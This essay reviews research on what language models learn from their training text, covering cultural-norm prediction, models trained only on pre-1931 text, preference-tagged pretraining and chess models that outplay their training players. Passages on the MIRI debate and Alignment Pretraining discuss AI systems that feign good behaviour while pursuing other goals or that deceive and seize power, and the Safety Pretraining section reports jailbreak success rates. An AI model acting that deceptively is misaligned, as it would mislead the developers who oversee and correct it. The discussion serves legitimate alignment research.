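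The models of 2023 are long out of date, and their bias did not all run in one direction. Santurkar and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that some models trained on human feedback leaned left. But the models in *AI Psychometrics* put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do, a pattern more typical of conservatives. The direction in which a model leans can depend on whether it is answering a poll about abortion or a questionnaire about moral principles.

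Predicting differences between countries is harder, and recent models do it poorly. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

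The models greatly underestimated how much the societies differed. Their estimates varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. The models also predicted poorly which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

The second fault matters more. A forecaster who hardly knows which countries are strict does best to guess close to the world average every time. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the guesses equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between guesses and true values, which here means roughly a quarter to a third of the true spread. By that standard, the models' estimates varied too much.

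The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally better on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly, though they call this provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. This fits what one would expect of models that predict text, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few people have written about how people in their country feel about reading a newspaper on a bus.

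The models' errors were smaller for more developed countries. Those countries also had less unusual norms and more variation between their ratings of different scenarios, both of which went with smaller errors. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some analyses all of it did. The familiar bias towards societies that produce a lot of text may therefore explain less of the link than it seems to.

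A clearer bias appeared when no society was named. In three cases out of four, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth those estimates were second closest. Oddly, the answers weren't especially close to the ratings Americans actually gave.

Eriksson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models lack knowledge of other societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. Asking in the local language helped a little, but not with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire and none of the models predicted the difference between the two countries. One weakness of the survey is that about 70% of its respondents were students, but students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

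The claim "better than nearly every individual" holds for everyday manners in the United States, but there is no good reason to extend it to the other 89 societies.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model's skill at predicting norms doesn't show whether it will follow them. A con artist, for example, also needs an excellent sense of what other people find acceptable. AI safety researchers have argued at length about how reassuring this skill should be.

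Much of that argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. In an old parable of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. The wish didn't specify that she should survive unhurt, or countless other things that people care about but wouldn't think to list. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that MIRI researchers had expected it to be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function.

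Barnett's point is that GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, so developers can use them, for instance by making GPT-4 a reward model for training another system. An AI could instead understand people perfectly and keep quiet or lie about it. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected a very intelligent AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values. The later results on American manners support his view that models can judge about as well as an ordinary person, but the results from 90 societies suggest that this probably means an ordinary American.

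In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky answered that he had always thought the hard part of alignment was getting the right thing into a superintelligence's preferences. He had never, since 1996, thought it would struggle to predict what people approve of. One reply on MIRI's side compares good predictions of human values to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful, but whose absence isn't the obstacle. Another points out that a program could also consult human values by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve alignment.

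A commenter found the phone analogy unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context for its decision, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning as it happens. This seems right, and it makes the model's judgement much more useful than a stranger's, but it doesn't explain why that judgement would affect what the rest of the system does.

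The MIRI side also argues that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI with a wrong idea of chemistry will make bad predictions, and training will correct it, but nothing in the world corrects an AI for wanting the wrong thing as long as it does its work well. One opponent replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad behaviour just as strongly. If a model learns never to lie and then fails on the cases where lying is right, more training can teach it the exceptions.

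The reply was that training rewards behaviour, and a bad motive can still produce good behaviour. An AI with quite different goals might work out that pleasing its developers was the best way to achieve them, and would then score as well as one that shared the developers' goals. A survey of manners has the same limitation, because a model that wanted to behave well and one that only wanted to appear to would both have reason to learn what people dislike, such as kissing at the movies.

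But if a second AI did try to do whatever the first one rated highly, the first one's mistakes would matter more than its average error of 0.68 points suggests. A system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest rating will tend to choose plans that the first AI overrates. Barnett accepts a version of this problem, and says that pushing a human-level specification of values to the extreme could bring out strange bugs, so people would still need scalable oversight.

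Barnett also asked the MIRI researchers to name a task in judging values that people can do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. One of them, Nate Soares, suggested training a model on nothing written after 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do, though he warned that this test measured the relevant ability only indirectly. He didn't expect the next generation of models to propose anything like the indirect answers that researchers have suggested since, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He argued that thinking of such an answer requires first noticing how hard it is to say directly what is worth pursuing, and that a model trained only on older text would have to notice this on its own.

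## Changing the training text: models of the past and altered corpora

Soares suggested training a model on nothing written after 1990, an experiment that would change the training text. If models get their norms from pretraining, different text should give them different norms. Some researchers have tested this by training a model only on old writing, which also shows whether it can work out things the writers didn't know. Others have used modern web text with one part changed.

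### A model that stops at 1930

The best-known model of the past is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford introduced in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. The cutoff is 1931 because American works published before then are out of copyright. Levine and colleagues call such models "vintage", a term borrowed from the AI researcher Owain Evans.

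All of this text had to be transcribed from paper, and ordinary scanning software makes many errors. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the people wear clothes of a "l^^ely e^merald ^reen". For the same amount of computing, models trained on such scans did only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning up the scans automatically raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software reads old pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which a model of the past is meant to exclude.

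Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing, but on modern web pages. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, on average. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models performed similarly in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest of the gap.

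Some of the gap may also come from the tests' wording. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other models on choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, then rewrote the scenes in 19th-century prose, so that someone baking cookies might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's score barely changed. A model reasons better in the kind of language it was trained on, so a modern test understates the ability of most models trained on old text.

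### Period attitudes

Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend its users. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used these attitudes in an experiment with 240 people in the United States and Britain. Half talked to talkie and half to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Each person then predicted how their model would judge situations adapted from old opinion polls, and why. One situation involved a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household.

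Beforehand, both groups thought people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. The group that then talked to talkie lowered its rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, level with its rating of the present. The GPT-5.5 group's rating fell only slightly, from 5.54 to 5.39.

This is indirect evidence about the models, because the experiment measured what people thought after interacting with them. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training. The version of talkie trained on web pages would have been a closer match, although web pages differ from old print in more ways than their date.

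Talkie's old-fashioned views probably didn't come from post-training, except through the old books it used. Levine and colleagues first trained the model on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works from the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, rate its answers, and finished with example conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The modern influence was visible in an earlier version, which came out of this training writing in listicles. If the process changed talkie's moral views, it probably made them more modern.

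The views are not a fair sample of 1930, though. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) argues that white, male and elite voices dominate the corpus, and that talkie presents bigotry as historical truth. It calls on the developers to release the training data and to build such models with historians and archivists. Modern models already lean towards the people who write the most, and in 1930 far fewer people could get into print.

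People can also ask a large modern model to play someone from the past, and it often has the facts to do so. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98 on knowledge and the chat version of talkie scored 23. But when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, talkie's base model came first in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on the longer answers because they assigned a higher probability to modern phrasing than to the authentic phrasing. Telling a modern model to forget the last hundred years doesn't reliably work either, as Yakura and colleagues note, whereas a model trained only on old text doesn't need that instruction.

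### Leaks from the future

That last claim depends on keeping all later text out of the corpus, which is very hard. Some documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents whose vocabulary looked too recent, but talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, along with details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

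Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 can bring in volumes published decades later.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events before and after its cutoff. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the earlier events and 0.0% of the 1,025 later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%, or about nine later events. This is reassuring, but the model recalled only about a third of the events it was supposed to learn, so its training text could have included many later events that it also failed to retain. They add that later social values may also have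 leaked in, and these are harder to detect than a date.

### Surprise at what happened next

If talkie knows little about the years after 1930, its predictions about them say something about foresight. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising talkie found each one. The measure is the pretraining loss in other units, which Luo and colleagues write as

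bits per byte = (total loss on the description) / (ln 2 × its length in bytes)

If a 100-byte description becomes more surprising by 0.2 bits per byte, the probability the model assigns to it falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Talkie's surprise at events rose after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of other historical models, but not in Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training data presumably covered all the events. The corpus clearly determines which events surprise a model.

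It is less clear how much of this is a failure of foresight. A description of the first satellite would get a low probability from talkie because it contains the word "Sputnik", even if talkie predicted that someone would soon put an object into orbit. A test of foresight would have to describe events in words from before 1931, and compare the probabilities talkie gives to events that happened and to plausible ones that didn't.

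### Teaching talkie to program

Levine and colleagues also gave talkie's family of models a task that no writer of their training texts had seen. They showed the models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

The old models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the function that decodes the message by copying the first one and changing a plus sign to a minus.

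Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the scoring is generous. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A model that mostly copies examples and occasionally changes a character would sometimes produce the minus sign by chance. The number of correct attempts out of 100 would distinguish between the two explanations better than the fact that at least one attempt was correct.

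Even so, a model trained on newspapers and patents can pick up a little of a new formal language from a handful of examples. None of the people who wrote its training text knew the language, and the model needed the examples to learn any of it.

### Could a model discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how such a test might work. Researchers would remove the theory from the training data, supply the observations available before the theory along with some consistency requirements, and check whether the model finds principles like Einstein's.

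Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the best-known attempt with GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, a model of 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on these efforts, says that Hla described to the model some observations that had puzzled physicists, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, he also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which had led him towards the theory. Once, the model answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing prose that read like respectable Victorian physics but was incoherent.

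The remark about pulses is hard to score because a reader who knows quantum theory will recognise it there in hindsight. A better test would ask for a measurable consequence. On Einstein's account, brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, while light of a higher frequency does give each one more energy. A model that had grasped the idea should be able to work this out and explain why the older wave theory is wrong here.

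Later training may also have helped the model. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern language models, which know quantum physics. Even if none of those answers mentioned physics, the model could have learned from them which kinds of explanation a modern reader likes. TypewriterLM's developers took more care, limiting every answer in its instruction training to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

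The many failures don't show much either, because GPT-1900 is a very weak model. On a set of harder school science questions, most with four options, its base version scored 24%, which is no better than guessing. It could recall only about 6% of the events before its cutoff. A modern model this weak couldn't work through general relativity even if given the textbook, so the failure doesn't show that old text was the obstacle. Hla's 1900 cutoff also made the task harder than the one Hassabis proposed, because it excluded special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box, both of which Einstein had published by 1911.

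A fair test needs a much larger model, and there may not be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues hoped to finish a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest of its kind. Newer projects have mostly added languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840.

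Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model of about 50 billion parameters. That would be a great improvement on talkie, but Llama 3 trained on fifteen times as much text, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 cutoff. Much of the physics writing would also be in German.

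Researchers could instead take a strong modern model and hide the names, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did with a 20-billion-parameter model. The model had to say which of two rival accounts of some findings reinterpreted them. Over five cases, three of them historical, it was right 87% of the time with real names and 48% with disguised names, where guessing gives 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identified it whatever the symbols were called. Hiding the names would therefore not stop a modern model from recognising relativity, the theory that Hassabis wants it to discover.

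### Whether the leap is possible at all

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks size is not the main obstacle. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he divides scientific reasoning into deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule in many examples) and abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling). He accepts that a modern language model could probably do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But there was too little data in 1915 to reach those assumptions by induction, and in his view language models have no mechanism for abduction. He suggests they would need a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

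GPT-1900's failure fits this argument, but any model that can't pass a school science test would be expected to fail too. Zhang reports a more relevant result, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but not the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each solar system, all of them wrong. As with the priest's list of eclipses, learning to predict didn't produce the general law. That doesn't show that it never can, and a model trained on orbits differs from a language model trained on text that includes Kepler.

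In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan himself sees real conceptual progress in the disproof. The system built on ideas already in the literature but introduced some small new abstractions, so it is hard to accept that AI systems can't form new concepts at all. Inventing a theory of space and time may still be much harder, but the difference now looks more like a matter of degree than Zahavy's argument allows.

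*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats a discovery as a true statement that isn't in the training data. A model can produce one only if it gives some probability to statements it has never seen, most of which are false. The paper describes a narrow frontier of reasonable conjectures between what the data already makes obvious and a much larger set of falsehoods, and derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations along that frontier. A model that never went beyond its training text would make few mistakes of this kind, but it would also make no discoveries. On this account, GPT-1900 produced both its statement about pulses of light and its many bad answers by giving probability to statements it hadn't seen. Hla, who knew the later physics, could tell them apart.

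### Labelling text as good or bad

Text from 1930 differs from the modern web in thousands of ways, so researchers can't tell from talkie which difference produces which attitude. Experiments that alter one part of a modern corpus can isolate the effect of that part. Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an influential early set of these experiments in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They aimed to reduce how often the models produced offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules.

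The method that worked best overall was conditional training. An automatic scorer first rates every sentence or line of code in the corpus. A program then puts a tag in front of each one, which marks it as good or bad depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The model trains on the tagged text in the ordinary way, with the tag as part of the context:

L = −log q(w | c, tag)

The model still learns to predict the bad text, but it learns that such text follows the bad tag. When people use the model, the program supplies the good tag and the model continues from there.

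Suppose that three in ten replies on a forum are abusive. An ordinary model that matched the forum would write an abusive reply 30% of the time. If the scorer catches two of the three abusive replies and tags the other eight replies as good, one of those eight is abusive. A model trained on the tagged text and asked for a good reply would then be abusive 12.5% of the time. The scorer's mistakes set the limit, because the model learns to imitate all the replies tagged as good, including the abusive ones the scorer missed.

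In the experiments, conditional training cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts chosen to provoke it. The models did about as well on ordinary language tasks as those with standard pretraining. Conditional training also worked much better than pretraining a model normally and correcting it afterwards with the same scores. Deleting the bad passages would be simpler, but a model that has never seen abuse may not recognise it from a user.

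Like the recorded scores in the Decision Transformer, the tags let a user ask for output like the better part of the corpus, while the model is still trained to predict. It isn't obvious that they let a model write better than the best text in its corpus. To do that, the model would have to extrapolate from "good" to something better than any example, and a scorer trained on human ratings might not give the result a high score.

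### Safer text and text about AI

Maini, Goyal and colleagues took the idea further in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to find harmful web pages and used a language model to rewrite such pages, adding context and warnings to the information. They also added examples of refusals and of moral explanations for them, and tagged harmful passages so that they could later steer the model away from them. Together these changes cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from the model from 38.8% to about 8%, with no loss on general tasks.

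They argue for doing this so early because, in their view, post-training is brittle and tends to suppress harmful patterns a model has already learned without removing them. The reduction is large, but it comes from several changes made together, so it is weaker evidence about which text matters than an experiment with a single change would be.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. The web is full of stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A chatbot is told that it is an AI system, so when it predicts what such a character does next, it might behave badly because the AIs in its training text do. To test this, the researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI. Some got extra synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, and others got extra documents in which they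 behave well.

The models then faced situations in which an AI could act well or badly. Extra text about bad AI made them choose the bad action more often, while extra text about good AI cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them.

Training text can change a model's conduct as well as its opinions, at least in written tests. As with the survey of manners, a model may know the approved choice without being disposed to make it. But that objection is weaker here, because the models compared were trained on different text about AI. If knowing the approved answer were enough, both kinds of model should have been able to give it.

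## A chess model that beats the players it learned from

With chess, unlike ordinary text, researchers can limit the skill of the players in the training data and then measure whether the model stays within that limit. Chess websites give every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and researchers can rate a program by having it play.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that a model trained to imitate people can outperform them, and worked out some of the conditions under which this happens. Many people would not expect this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, warns that a model trained to imitate someone "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator".

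### Why sampling from the average isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues call everyone who produces training data an expert, however badly they play. Each expert is a function, f₁ to fₖ, that gives a probability to every possible answer to a question, which in chess means every move in a position. Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test questions. A model f trained on the experts' answers achieves transcendence if

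R(f) > max{R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)}

so it has to beat the best of its experts, not just the average one.

Proposition 1 shows that an ideal model can't do this by simply sampling its answers. The theory assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, as in the example of Australia's capital. The expected reward is linear in these probabilities, which means that averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their rewards:

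R(f) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If three players score 40, 50 and 60, the model scores 50. This is a precise version of Millidge's ceiling on a model that matches its data perfectly.

The proof works because the model gives one sampled answer at a time. If the answer is a number, a model can instead give the average estimate, which may be closer to the truth than any single person's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives an exact condition for when a simple type of model that learns from several imperfect supervisors beats the best of them. The model's error is the error it would have made with perfect labels plus the part of the supervisors' combined errors that it can reproduce, and this sum must be smaller than the best supervisor's own error. Chess moves can't be averaged, so a chess model needs another way to combine its players'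 choices.

### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake that the other two never make. Averaging their choices gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the three mistakes 20%. A model that samples from this average finds the best move 40% of the time, like each of the players. But a model that always picks the most probable move finds the best move every time, because each mistake is less probable.

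If all three players make the same mistake, the average gives that mistake 60%, and the top move is always wrong. Lowering the temperature helps in the first case and hurts in the second:

| Temperature | Best move found if the mistakes differ | Best move found if the mistake is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. In Proposition 2, they state that sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best expert if and only if always taking the top answer does.

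A move can win the vote without a majority. In the example, the best move wins with 40%, even though each player's most likely move is a mistake. If the three players each suggested one move and broke ties at random, they would find the best move only about half the time. The model does better because it has learned from many games how often the players choose each move, so it effectively counts thousands of votes.

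Those votes can even come from one person. Proposition 3 covers a single expert who gives a random answer some of the time and the best answer otherwise. Suppose a player faces 30 legal moves, deliberately plays the best one 10% of the time, and picks a random legal move the other 90%. The best move then has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%. This player is terrible, but a model that learned from them and always chose the most probable move would play perfectly.

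Proposition 4 is about specialists. Suppose ten players each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. In any position, one player always plays the best move and the other nine each play it with probability 1 in 30, so the best move's average probability is again 13%. Each player finds the best move in about 13% of positions, while the model's top move is right in all of them.

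Real players blunder because a bad move looks good, and it often looks good to other people too, so their mistakes aren't random choices from all the legal moves. The propositions show that transcendence is possible, but only an experiment can show how far real players' mistakes cancel out.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues used a database of about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained models of 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named each model after its rating cap, such as ChessFormer 1000.

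The models read the games as plain text and learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not give them the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board, so they had to infer where the pieces stood from the list of moves. If a model failed to write a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game. To rate the models, the researchers measured the strength of weakened versions of Stockfish on Lichess, then had each model play 300 games against them.

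At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 would suggest. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent should score over 90% against them, so ChessFormer 1000 was much better than anyone whose games it had seen. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

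To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at near-zero temperature and compared each move with 100 moves sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The researchers attribute the higher rating mainly to these large gains in relatively few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose a queen at the critical moment. If different players make different mistakes, a vote among them avoids most of these blunders.

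The vote was much worse at finding the best move. ChessFormer 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 23% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 30% of the time near zero. Even near zero, a third of its moves were outside Stockfish's top five. If the players' mistakes had been as random as those in Proposition 3, the model would have found the best move almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models at different temperatures on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models did better at low temperatures. This suggests that the temperature effect isn't limited to chess. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result isn't evidence of transcendence. They also say that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't.

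### Why the third model stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its players were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. The mistakes that remain at 1500 would then mostly be ones that players at that level share.

To check this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and measured how varied players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. They expected variety to fall as the rating cap rose, and it did. But most middlegame positions never repeat, so the measure mainly covers openings and endgames. It also counts both varied good moves and varied mistakes, so variety may have fallen simply because players agree more as they get better.

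A stronger test would vary how much the players' mistakes differ while keeping their skill the same. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this in a small simulation. Five labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions differed a lot and the temperature was low.

Another possible explanation is that a small model that isn't given the board position can't play much better than 1500, whatever its data. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a newer chess model, provides some evidence against this. Badanin tested ChessFormer 1500 and Chess-GPT against a weakened Stockfish. Chess-GPT is about the same size and also reads games character by character, but it doesn't have the 1500 cap. It scored 1873, and ChessFormer 1500 scored 1733. These scores are on Stockfish's scale,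 not Lichess's, so 1733 doesn't mean that ChessFormer 1500 plays better than the players it learned from.

### Stronger players look ahead

Other researchers had already seen this pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, a 2021 paper by Jacob, Wu and colleagues, discussed the Maia models, each of which imitates Lichess players in a narrow range of ratings. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia models seemed to outplay the people they imitated, because they averaged away individual mistakes. But as the players' ratings rose, the models' strength rose much less. The model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 fell hundreds of points short of them. In Go, models that imitated top players had only reached the level of a middling expert.

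A likely reason is that strong players calculate many moves ahead, while these models choose a move without searching through possible continuations. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search made their models better at predicting human moves, especially those of stronger players. *Matilda* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Go, where search helped predict professionals' moves but made almost no difference for amateurs.

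In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested how much search adds to a model's play. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million human games labelled with the players' ratings. In one version, they told it to play like someone rated 2500, a level that only 0.4% of Lichess players exceed, and to always take its top move. This version comfortably outplayed weak opponents but lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400. Another version looked ahead, using Allie's own predictions of who would win, and performed at a rating of 2528 against opponents rated 2500.

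Allie had therefore learned enough from human games to play at about grandmaster level, but only with search. The version with search was set to match its opponents' strength, so the result doesn't show whether it could have beaten the best of them.

Low temperature also did not turn the games of champions into superhuman play. Badanin trained separate versions of his model on the games of 14 top players, including Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov, and had each version play its most probable legal move. All 14 versions scored between 1850 and 1910 on the Stockfish scale, close to the starting model's 1890. This is weak evidence of a limit because the training sets were small, at most 20,000 games per player.

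In Badanin's comparison, Maia-3 scored 2271, the highest of the models that learned only from human games and used no search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built it in *Chessformer*, and its design is unrelated to that of the similarly named ChessFormer. A much smaller DeepMind model, with 9 million parameters, scored 2403 without search, and a larger version scored 2584. DeepMind had trained both on Stockfish's evaluations of moves. A model can therefore play well without search if its training data contains the results of another program's search. However, the programs that beat world champions have relied on their own search, sometimes combined with learning from games against themselves.

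### Playing worse than it could

A model that imitates weak players may have learned more about chess than its moves suggest. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in Maia-2, which predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered when set to a beginner's rating but found the best move when set to a strong player's.

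They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was imitating. When they retrained only the last layer, which turns this activity into a choice of move, the model imitating the lowest ratings found the best move in 83% of held-out positions, up from 14%.

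This is close to Yudkowsky's example of the actress who only performs a man's mistakes. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and Jiao and colleagues used only positions that it could already solve when imitating one. The result shows that a model can have knowledge that it doesn't use when it imitates a weak player. It would take a separate test to find out whether this is also true of a model like ChessFormer 1000, which never saw a strong player.

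### Positions that nobody has played

The theory in *Transcendence* assumes that every expert answers every question. In chess this stops being true after about 15 moves, when most positions are new and the training games contain no moves from them. ChessFormer then has to rely on what people did in positions that are similar in some useful way.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far this kind of generalisation goes, and found that their model coped well with positions slightly outside its training data but badly with very strange ones. They trained it on Stockfish's choices, but removed every position that had extra pieces from promoted pawns, such as a third queen. On puzzles with only one good move, the model agreed with Stockfish 70.5% of the time on familiar types of position and 67.7% on the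 types they had removed. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it still made a legal move 90% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Most human text is even further from the theory's assumption, because people choose what to write about. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such cases and distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Because the names were invented, the facts were new to the models.

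*Skill denoising* is the kind of voting that ChessFormer does. In an experiment with simulated experts, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, such as the wrong country for a city. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a small GPT-2 model trained on their text completed over 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert. A model can exceed its sources this way only if it learns from many people whose mistakes are independent, and real writers' mistakes often aren't.

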